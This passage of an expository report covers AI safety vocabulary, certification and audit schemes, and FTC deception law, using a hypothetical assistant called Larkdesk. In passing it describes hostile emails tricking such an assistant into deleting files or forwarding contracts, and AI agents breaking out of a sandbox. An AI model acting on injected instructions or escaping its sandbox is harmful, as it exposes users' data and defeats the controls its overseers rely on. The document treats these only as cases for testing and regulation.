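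Small changes in wording can change what a definition requires. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under "any circumstances". The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary uses the same definition but replaces that phrase with "a variety of circumstances". Hardly any real system could meet the first version, but most could probably meet the second. ISO and IEC published both documents in July 2022, so the difference can't be due to a change in technology.

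The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary also shortened an older definition of privacy. The older version defined it as freedom from intrusion into a person's private life when the intrusion comes from "undue or illegal gathering and use of data". The newer version drops the condition about data. Suppose Larkdesk's contract lets staff read customers' messages. Under the older definition, the maker could argue that this was neither undue nor illegal. That argument would be harder to make under the newer one.

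Definitions of "security" differ even more. An earlier ISO/IEC report describes it as the degree to which a system gives people only the data access they should have. The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary describes it as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts. If Larkdesk accidentally sent a contract to the wrong client, that would be a security failure under the first definition but not the second.

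ISO and IEC deliberately keep different definitions of some terms, because "reliability" means something slightly different in cybersecurity than it does for a machine part. Engineers can manage this because technical documents normally state which definition they use, but advertisements rarely do. If a law required sellers to use safety words "as defined in an international standard", Larkdesk's maker could pick whichever definition its product met. To prevent this, the law would have to name one document and one edition.

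A presentation by ETSI (2025) listed a separate document of AI terms, TS 104 050, aligned with the international ones and meant for both experts and less informed readers. A definition that buyers can understand would be especially useful in advertising.

### "Safety", "security" and *anquan*

Specialists also disagree about the boundary between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent. By its definitions, a safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks.

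They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to check whether noise has changed anything. This works well against accidents but fails against an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

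If Larkdesk deletes a folder because it misread an instruction, that is a safety failure by these definitions. If a stranger's email tricks it into deleting the folder, that is a security failure that also causes harm. The buyer loses the same files either way, but a tester would need ordinary office tasks to find the safety fault and hostile emails to find the security fault.

Misuse, such as the blackmailer's threatening letters, is harder to classify because the harm is deliberate but nobody has attacked Larkdesk. Lin and colleagues count tricking a model past its filters as a security problem, but place misuse in general where safety and security overlap. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a major 2025 review, treats malicious use as a safety matter. Their own vocabulary isn't always strict. They use "guardrails" for protective mechanisms in both fields and list content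 filters as a way to align AI with human values, so one filter could count as both a guardrail and a form of alignment.

Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* (whose English title begins "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) proposes that computer scientists keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for arrangements that protect people and buildings.

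Zhao gives the example of a carmaker that argues its self-driving car can handle every known hazard. An attacker could invalidate that argument by installing a malicious software update that changes how the car perceives the road. Zhao fears that if reviewers' papers use *anquan* for both hazards and attacks, reviewers may only ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence that the car rejects forged updates.

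Zhao thinks the strongest objection to the new term, *anbao*, is that *anquan* is already fixed in laws, textbooks and the titles of standards. The proposal therefore leaves official names alone and asks authors to add the new term beside them. Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, and Zhao replies that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" partly from children's play.

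Zhao relies on examples and does not measure how often the shared word causes mistakes. English speakers have separate words, "safety" and "security", and still confuse them, so a second word may not be enough. But official bodies do treat the difference as important. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise national security and criminal misuse.

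### An attempt to define "end-to-end encryption"

Messaging companies advertise end-to-end encryption to millions of people who couldn't explain it, much as AI companies advertise sandboxes. In February 2021 a group led by Mallory Knodel, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, proposed a definition of end-to-end encryption to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF designs the protocols computers use to communicate. Anyone can join its discussions, and it decides by rough consensus rather than formal votes.

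The last version is Knodel, Celi and colleagues (2023), in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*. It requires four properties between the "ends" of a conversation:

- Confidentiality: only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message.
- Integrity: the recipient can tell if anyone has changed it on the way.
- Authenticity: each side can verify who the other is.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who breaks into a device today can't use its keys to decrypt messages captured earlier.

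Knodel and colleagues added a section on what users expect, where they wrote that no third party should access message content by any method, including software that scans messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Otherwise, a company could read every message before encrypting it, even if the encryption were perfect.

Objections began as early as July 2021, when Lear (2021) replied to Knodel's request for time at a meeting. Lear hoped the group did not mean to redefine a term in use since at least 1984, and thought they were really describing an ideal that systems should aim for.

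Rescorla (2022) objected more fundamentally that the IETF designs protocols, while the draft described whole systems. Rescorla compared three messaging services. The first encrypts messages on their way to a server, which can read them. The second encrypts them all the way to each person's app. The third works like the first, except that the messaging program runs on the server and people use it through a web page. Rescorla agreed that only the second is end-to-end encrypted as a system, but thought this didn't help protocol designers, who need to know whether a protocol makes such a system possible.

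The critic and the drafters agreed on the examples but disagreed about whether the IETF should publish the definition. "Sandboxed" could face the same difficulty. A committee of virtualisation experts could define a good virtual machine, but a buyer wants to know about all of Larkdesk, including the parts that run outside the virtual machine.

Hallam-Baker (2022), who had spent four years building end-to-end encrypted systems, preferred a checklist to a yes-or-no definition, which would hide partial progress. An old email system, for example, might meet two of ten criteria today and five later. Hallam-Baker also asked who counts as a third party. If Alice writes to a company's support agent, she probably wants a colleague to take over when the agent is away, so the employer is not really an outsider. If she writes to her broker, the law in most places requires the firm to record the conversation.

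Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI assistants inside encrypted apps are compatible with end-to-end encryption.

In October 2022 the IETF accidentally announced a "last call" for the draft, the final round of comments before approval. Wouters (2022), the IETF official sponsoring the draft, apologised for having "pressed some wrong buttons" and wrote that there was clearly no consensus yet. Knodel and colleagues revised the draft several more times, the last in June 2023. It has since expired, and the IETF's record, *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, lists no official responsible for it.

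The meaning of "end-to-end encryption" is still changing. In June 2026, the draft *End-to-End Encryption for HTTP APIs Using X25519 and AES-GCM* (Vasylenko, 2026) applied the term to traffic between a program and a web service, where the service's server can be one of the ends. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it carries no official weight, but a chatbot company that adopted this meaning could call its product end-to-end encrypted and still read every prompt.

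### Company influence and slow committees

Critics of official definitions worry that the companies being regulated will write them. ISO gives each interested national body the right to a place on a committee, but that right doesn't prevent the body from sending experts who work for those companies. A large company can also more easily pay someone to spend years in meetings than a small one can.

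The ETSI standard shows some signs of company influence. Six of the 25 documents in its reference list come wholly or partly from companies (Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM). The only one with "guardrails" in its title is NVIDIA's, and "guardrails" is the only one of the four words that ETSI defines. But this doesn't prove that ETSI took its definition from NVIDIA, and twelve of the references come from governments or other public bodies. ETSI also placed duties on industry that a committee serving only sellers would have had little reason to include, such as telling users in advance about model changes.

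The encryption draft doesn't fit the theory of industry control very well. People from a civil liberties group, a browser company and the Internet Society, a nonprofit, helped write it. The objections quoted above were about the IETF's role and the meaning of the words, and none defended looser advertising, though participants could have had commercial motives they didn't mention. A proper test would compare committee members' employers with the changes those members asked for and won.

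The evidence that standards lag is stronger. By March 2027, ISO/IEC 22989 will have gone more than four and a half years without its generative AI terms, and the ETSI standard doesn't define an AI agent. But ETSI took only eight months to turn its specification into a full European standard, so a committee can move fairly quickly when it starts from an existing text.

Writing standards in haste also carries risks. ETSI's standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems", which is nearly the opposite of what the term suggests. ETSI presumably meant those affected indirectly. The wording passed the review and the vote, and national bodies in Europe then had to adopt it.

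## Do security certificates and labels stay truthful?

An agreed definition of "sandboxed" would help buyers only if somebody checked products against it honestly. Earlier seals and labels have a poor record, especially where nobody rechecked the work. An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that better incentives can fix much of this problem.

### What a certificate can cover

A certificate or label may rest on any of three kinds of evidence:

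- **A management process.** An auditor confirms that Larkdesk's maker has a procedure for reviewing risks before each release and that staff follow it.
- **Tested properties.** A laboratory tries to get data out of Larkdesk's sandbox and reports what happened.
- **The seller's own declaration.** The maker fills in a form, and the label repeats its answers.

Audits for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, check a company's procedures and don't test how its model behaves. Suppose Larkdesk's maker lists hostile emails as a risk, puts someone in charge of it and schedules a review. An auditor could find all of this in order while Larkdesk was still forwarding contracts to strangers. The certificate still has some value, because a company without procedures would probably take longer to notice the problem.

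In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over customer data. One control might be that employees lose their logins on the day they leave, and the auditor would check a sample of departures. The audit is useful evidence for a claim that an AI product is "private", but the auditor can complete it without sending the model a prompt. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to examine a report's scope and how rigorously the auditor tested before relying on it.

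*Frontier AI Auditing* describes conventional security audits as mature and checks for AI-specific risks as far less developed. It also warns that a product can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm once a developer gives it tools and lets it work for hours.

### AI schemes on offer in late 2026

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents created by the AI Underwriting Company, comes closer to testing the product. Sellers pay to have their agents certified. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with the standard, describes 51 requirements, a yearly review of the company's controls and technical tests at least every quarter. According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, auditors review the live product's code, settings and logs. The agent must also undergo testing with thousands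 of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The British standards company BSI sells AIUC-1 certification too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. These firms all earn money from the scheme, so their praise is weak evidence. Buyers also can't tell from the phrase "thousands of prompts" how many of those prompts succeeded.

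If Larkdesk's maker released a version every month, two of every three versions could reach customers between these quarterly tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists certified companies in its registry. Two anonymous websites name some of them. The first, stateofai.pages.dev, reports that the software company UiPath received a certificate in March 2026. *AIUC-1*, on ai-era.pages.dev, adds ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

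The first of these sites also estimates that ISO/IEC 42001 certification costs a company of 200 to 500 employees $180,000 to $320,000. If a maker earned $30 per customer, as in an earlier example, even the lower figure would use up the earnings from 6,000 customers. The estimate is rough, but it supports the worry about small firms.

| Scheme | What someone checks | Who checks | Who pays | How long a result lasts |
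|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | A certification body | The organisation | Three years, with yearly visits |
| SOC 2 | Controls over customer data | An accounting firm | The company | The report covers a stated date or period |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour and the controls around it | An authorised auditor | The seller | Yearly review, with tests at least every quarter |
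| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | From one system up to a whole company | Independent auditors | Undecided | Until a key assumption stops being true |

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information | Already |
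| 2 | Months | Internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years | Full access to all models, and any process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Surprise inspections, checks of hardware and several audit teams | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that deliberately deceives them. At level 1 they rely heavily on what the company tells them. A company that advertised "independently audited" without giving the level would therefore leave out something important.

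The levels are a proposal and not yet a mark that companies can buy, though some recent assessments resemble level 1. Brundage and colleagues suggest studying whether auditors could be paid by insurers, through an industry levy or from a fund run by a regulator, but they do not recommend any way of paying them. Insurers have a reason to want accurate findings, because they pay when something goes wrong. Two of the paper's contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers took on this role.

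Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a set of tests and process checks that companies can run on their own AI systems. It sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. Its results can support a seller's declaration, but they are not a certificate.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, websites such as eBay displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

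| Popular websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a competitor | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these figures, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor trust a site slightly less. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

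Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also did not match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. The study is therefore weak evidence that TRUSTe broke its own rules, but good evidence that the seal was a poor guide to a site's safety.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If bad sites are especially likely to seek a seal, a certifier can reject some of them and still have a higher proportion of bad sites among those it certifies than there is among sites in general.

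The seal also seems to have become less reliable. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

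TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from those it refused. But BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so the fee incentive can't be the whole explanation. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. BBBOnLine's better result could be due to chance, since only 287 sites had its seal. Its checks caused a backlog, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

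The FTC later alleged that between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to settle for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recheck. The FTC (2015) finalized the settlement in March 2015.

In 2017 TRUSTe also settled with New York's attorney general, who, according to the law firm Hunton, alleged that it had failed to scan "most or all" of the children's pages of 32 customers for tracking software. The FTC had approved TRUSTe to run its children's privacy programme. The settlements do not prove either set of allegations, but they suggest that a certifier's work still needs checking after a regulator approves it.

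### App-store privacy labels

Apple and Google require app makers to declare what data their apps collect, and turn these declarations into a label in their app stores. Apple states that it has not verified these declarations. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and found that the labels of 3,423, or 67%, did not match the data the apps sent. The researchers had looked for apps that used sensitive data or had inconsistent privacy statements, so the share among all apps was probably lower.

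Google's labels did no better in a similar test. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) found that 81% of almost 5,000 Android apps misrepresented what they collected or shared.

Many of these errors may be honest. App makers often add ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies without knowing what it collects. Xiao and colleagues read the instructions that 18 of these companies gave for filling in Apple's label and found 14 of them incomplete, wrong or vague. One company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its instructions didn't tell app makers to declare this. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites research in which developers struggled with Google's abstract definitions. Still, Arkalakis and colleagues traced mismatches to the app's own code in 41% of cases.

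App makers also have a reason to leave information off their labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study in which demand for apps fell when their labels disclosed sensitive data. An honest app maker may therefore lose customers to one that under-reports, much as careful sellers do in Akerlof's model.

Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with the same apps' privacy policies. Over 90% had at least one mismatch, but this figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers used a language model to read the policies and made 28 comparisons per app, covering the collection and sharing of 14 kinds of data. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of being wrong because of a model error, about 76% of apps whose labels matched their policies would appear to have a mismatch.

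Their finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed is more reliable. But it comes from comparing two statements by the same company, so it can't show which one was true.

A label that relied on Larkdesk's maker to declare how long Larkdesk keeps messages could fail in the same ways. If Larkdesk ran on another company's model, Larkdesk's maker might not know what that company kept.

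### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused it in *Delve* (2026) of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with the standards. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include fabricated evidence and audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. IANS warns that customers who relied on flawed certificates may face legal risk themselves.

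An online article, *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error. It also says that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker.

Neither the lawsuit nor Y Combinator's decision proves these allegations. Reports written from one template would share wording and typing errors even if the audits behind them were real. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to compare the reports with records of what the auditors tested.

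### An experiment with auditors' pay

False audit reports are better documented in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. Audits often cost less than the measurements alone should have, which suggests auditors sometimes skipped them.

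About half the factories stayed in the existing system. The researchers changed four things for the others:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

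Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a factory met the pollution limit. The changes cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Factories with the new audits also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones reduced their pollution the most.

In the earlier example of AI assistants, certification was no longer worthwhile for careful makers once about 31% of certified products were poor. In Gujarat's existing system, false passes made up at least 29% of all passes, which is close to that limit.

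The existing rules already allowed the regulator to ban dishonest auditors and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that, in a preliminary analysis, more government inspections did not significantly reduce pollution. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed few additional costly penalties.

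Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The rechecks cost about $180 per factory per year. Pollution is easier to recheck than many properties of AI, because a second engineer can take the same measurement at the same chimney.

### Labels for connected devices

Security labels for cameras, routers and other connected devices are a closer comparison for AI products, because software updates can change a device after testing.

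| Mark | Who checks the device | Compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | The maker at levels 1 and 2, and an approved laboratory as well at levels 3 and 4 | Not for most devices | In use since 2020 |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Independent laboratories and label administrators | No | Still in preparation in April 2026 |
| CE marking under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | The maker for most products, and an outside body for some riskier ones | Yes | Main duties due to apply from December 2027 |

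Level 1 of Singapore's label covers basics such as security updates and no shared default password. Level 2 adds a secure design process. At level 3 a laboratory analyses the device's software, and at level 4 it also tries to break in. The label shows the level, so buyers can tell a maker's promise from a laboratory test. An AI label could likewise show whether "sandboxed" is the maker's promise or has been tested by a laboratory.

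The American scheme shows how much a label can depend on one organisation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the scheme's framework in March 2024. It conditionally approved 11 companies and organisations to issue labels (FCC, 2026) and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead them. *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over UL's links to China, including a joint venture and testing sites there. UL withdrew that December.

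Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had defended the choice of UL by arguing that the FCC could simply require it to test devices outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026).

In April 2026, the FCC named the nonprofit ioXt Alliance to replace UL as lead administrator. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) explains that staff were still reviewing UL's first recommendations and had not yet opened them to public comment. The government does not fund the lead administrator, so the organisations that issue labels are expected to share its costs.

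CE marking will reach almost every connected product sold in the EU, but for most of them it will rest on the maker's own assessment, so shoppers who assume a laboratory has approved the product will usually be wrong. Unlike the app stores' labels, though, it is backed by law, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

Only Singapore's scheme has run long enough to show whether a label makes devices more secure. The number of labels issued would not show this, because makers may apply mainly for devices that were already secure. A better test would measure how the security of makers' products changed after they joined the scheme, and compare that with the change in similar products from makers that did not join.

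### Keeping a Larkdesk certificate honest

Surprise rechecks probably deserve the highest priority. TRUSTe relied mainly on complaints and on what sites said about themselves, and the app stores relied on app makers. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that someone might repeat their work and that mistakes could cost them money.

Rechecks could be cheap for some AI products. A tester could buy an ordinary Larkdesk subscription under an invented name and repeat part of the original sandbox test without alerting the maker, which could otherwise tighten its filters for the week. The certified product might also differ from the one customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using statistical signatures to confirm that the company released the same model that auditors examined.

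An expiry date helps only if somebody enforces it, and TRUSTe allegedly let sites keep seals that nobody had rechecked. A certificate for Larkdesk could instead name version 4.2 and lapse automatically when the maker changed the model, the tools or the network rules. Buyers could check in a public register whether the certificate was still valid.

Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the chance of not getting caught. Suppose a lenient certifier keeps a client worth $8,000 a year, and inspectors recheck one certificate in five. If a recheck always exposes a false certificate, the certifier must expect getting caught to cost more than $40,000 for leniency to be unprofitable, since 0.2 × $40,000 = $8,000. TRUSTe paid far less, at $200 per missed recheck. The AI Underwriting Company faces a different kind of penalty because it also insures AI agents and could lose money on a badly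 tested one. But it also gains when more sellers want certificates, and it isn't clear which incentive is stronger.

Larkdesk's maker could pay into a common fund whose managers assign the tester, so that the tester needn't fear losing a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. BBBOnLine's record suggests that a certifier paid by its customers can still be strict but may struggle to grow.

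These safeguards would work better for "sandboxed" than for "private". Auditors could recheck a "sandboxed" claim from an ordinary account, but to recheck whether Larkdesk's maker deletes messages, they would need the right to search the company's own systems unannounced. A seller is much less likely to accept that voluntarily.

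## How far does existing law reach loose safety claims?

Larkdesk's maker can ignore every certificate and label, but it must still obey the general ban on deceptive selling. US regulators have used that ban against a company that called its padlocks unbreakable and another that called its video calls end-to-end encrypted. In both cases, investigators could cite a fact that contradicted the claim. No court seems to have ruled yet on an AI seller's loose use of "sandboxed", "guardrailed" or "aligned", although California is now asking a court to decide whether OpenAI misled people about its sandboxes.

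### The deception test applied to "runs in a secure sandbox"

The FTC published its test for deception in 1983. Under a later restatement (FTC, 2016), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and would probably affect what they do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Fair (2019) notes in an outline of advertising law that it doesn't have to prove injury either.

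Suppose Larkdesk's maker advertises that Larkdesk "runs in a secure sandbox". The FTC would ask three questions:

1. What does the claim convey to a reasonable buyer?
2. Is that message false, or does the seller lack evidence for it?
3. Does it matter to the decision to buy?

According to its guidance on food advertising, the FTC first identifies what an advertisement claims. Larkdesk's maker states outright that there is a sandbox and that it is secure. Buyers could also conclude that everything Larkdesk does happens inside the sandbox, that a hostile email can't make it leak their files, and that somebody has checked.

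If an implied meaning is clear from the advertisement, the FTC can rely on its own reading. Otherwise, it may require evidence of what consumers expect, usually a survey. A claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable buyers, even if most are not misled.

A survey for this case could show one group the advertisement and another group the same advertisement with its safety wording replaced by "runs code in a separate environment". If 45% of the first group and 27% of the second thought that Larkdesk couldn't leak their files, the original wording would account for the difference of 18 percentage points. That would probably be enough, since courts have accepted figures of around 15% in false advertising suits between competitors.

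Whether a safety claim is deceptive can depend on its audience. When a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it. Software engineers would probably take "sandbox" to cover only the code that Larkdesk runs, so the same sentence could be lawful in a trade magazine but deceptive in an advertisement to the general public.

The FTC could then show that the message is false, for example by getting a marked file out of the sandbox, or that the maker had no reasonable basis for the claim when it ran the advertisement. To decide how much evidence a seller needs, the agency weighs the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts think reasonable. A leaked contract can be very expensive, while trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox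 costs almost nothing, so Larkdesk's maker would have trouble defending a failure to run even that test. If it had advertised an "independently tested" sandbox, it would also need the independent test.

This partly answers the worry about companies that never test their products and so have no damaging report for investigators to find. Something still has to prompt the FTC to ask for evidence, but if it asks and Larkdesk's maker has none, the agency can win without demonstrating an escape from the sandbox.

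The third question is whether the claim matters to buyers. The FTC normally presumes that a seller's express claims and safety claims do. Larkdesk's maker could try to rebut this presumption by showing that customers ignored the sandbox and chose the product for its price.

The FTC would therefore have a strong case if the sandbox leaked or nobody had tested it, but a weaker one if the sandbox worked and a contract got out by email, which Larkdesk had permission to send. The weaker case would depend on whether buyers thought "runs in a secure sandbox" covered email, and the FTC would probably need the survey.

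Sellers can sometimes be liable even if they make no explicit safety claim. The 1983 statement lists sales of "systematically defective products" without adequate disclosure among the practices the FTC has found deceptive. It also treats every sale as an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose. A company could therefore be liable for selling a sandbox that didn't confine the code running inside it, even if it never used the word "secure".

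### Six cases about security and AI claims

The FTC has settled several cases in which a word or figure about protection was central. Settlements don't prove the allegations.

| Company and year | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2020 | Video calls had "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". | Zoom held keys that could have given it access to meetings, and used weaker encryption than it claimed. | A security programme with outside assessments, and no payment |
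| Tapplock, 2020 | Its smart padlocks were secure and "unbreakable". | Researchers could open a lock in seconds and get at customers' data. | A security programme with outside assessments, and no payment |
| NGL, 2024 | AI filtered bullying out of an anonymous messaging app. | The claim was false. | $5 million in total, and a ban on marketing such apps to under-18s |
| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects. | The scanners missed some weapons and stopped people carrying harmless objects. | A right for some schools to cancel their contracts, and no payment |
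| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias, and photographs couldn't fool it. | The company lacked the evidence. | Testing before any similar claim, and no payment |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. | Accuracy on non-academic text was 53.2%. | Evidence for future claims, a notice to customers, and no payment |

Zoom's case is the best evidence that regulators can act without an official definition. The FTC finalised the order in February 2021, the same month that Knodel's group first proposed a definition of end-to-end encryption to the IETF. The engineers never agreed on a definition, but the FTC didn't need one, because Zoom held the keys to its customers' meetings, which almost any definition would rule out. A service whose employees could read messages only after a customer reported abuse would have been harder to judge.

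Tapplock is the case closest to a "secure sandbox" claim, but it was an easy one because a researcher could open the "unbreakable" lock in seconds. OpenAI's sandbox would be a harder case because skilled agents took days to defeat it. The FTC would have to show that buyers expected protection against that kind of attack.

NGL's claim about its AI filter resembles calling a product "guardrailed". The company paid $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 penalty, according to State AG Report. But the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney also accused it of using fake messages to sell subscriptions, hiding recurring charges and collecting children's data without parental consent. The settlement therefore doesn't show how much a false claim about an AI filter would have cost by itself.

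Like any filter, Evolv's scanners could miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. In one incident the FTC described, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. A seller could truthfully advertise either setting by mentioning only the type of error that setting reduced.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claim about bias was "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated", so the agency didn't have to prove that the software was biased. Its order requires IntelliVision to do competent testing and record how it did so before making such claims again. This is close to what supporters of published measurements want, but the order binds only one company, and rivals that know about it may still risk making untested claims.

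### When a vague word becomes a factual claim

Sellers rarely test the puffery defence against the FTC, because they usually settle. D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, fought longer than most. The FTC sued the company in 2017 over security flaws in products it had advertised as "easy to secure" and as having "advanced network security". A federal judge dismissed some of the other claims but let the one about router advertising proceed. D-Link settled in 2019, shortly before trial, and agreed to a security programme. The judge's ruling suggests that "secure" can be a factual claim, at least when a company uses it beside descriptions of particular features, as D-Link did.

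Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not proved that the claim affected what customers bought.

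"Sandboxed" is closer to a factual claim, since a tester can check whether a sandbox exists. On its own, "aligned with your values" looks more like the pizza slogan. But if Larkdesk's maker put it above a chart of how rarely Larkdesk deceives people, a court could well treat it as a factual claim about what the chart shows. This gives cautious sellers an incentive to publish fewer figures, because a slogan is easier to defend as a boast without evidence beside it.

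### ChatGPT's safety for children

Eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Ten mainly object to how the company presented ChatGPT to the public, and California objects to what it said about testing its models. None of the courts has yet decided whether a safety claim was deceptive.

Florida sued first, on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman,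 the chief executive, personally liable.

So far the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Part of Florida's complaint alleges violations of the federal law on children's online privacy. In September, more than three months after Florida sued, the judge sent the case back, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims of this kind, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

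Later that month, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without "third-party guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge who granted the first request would have to define "guardrails" so that OpenAI knew how to comply. Florida's legal definition of the word could then come from a court rather than a legislature or standards body.

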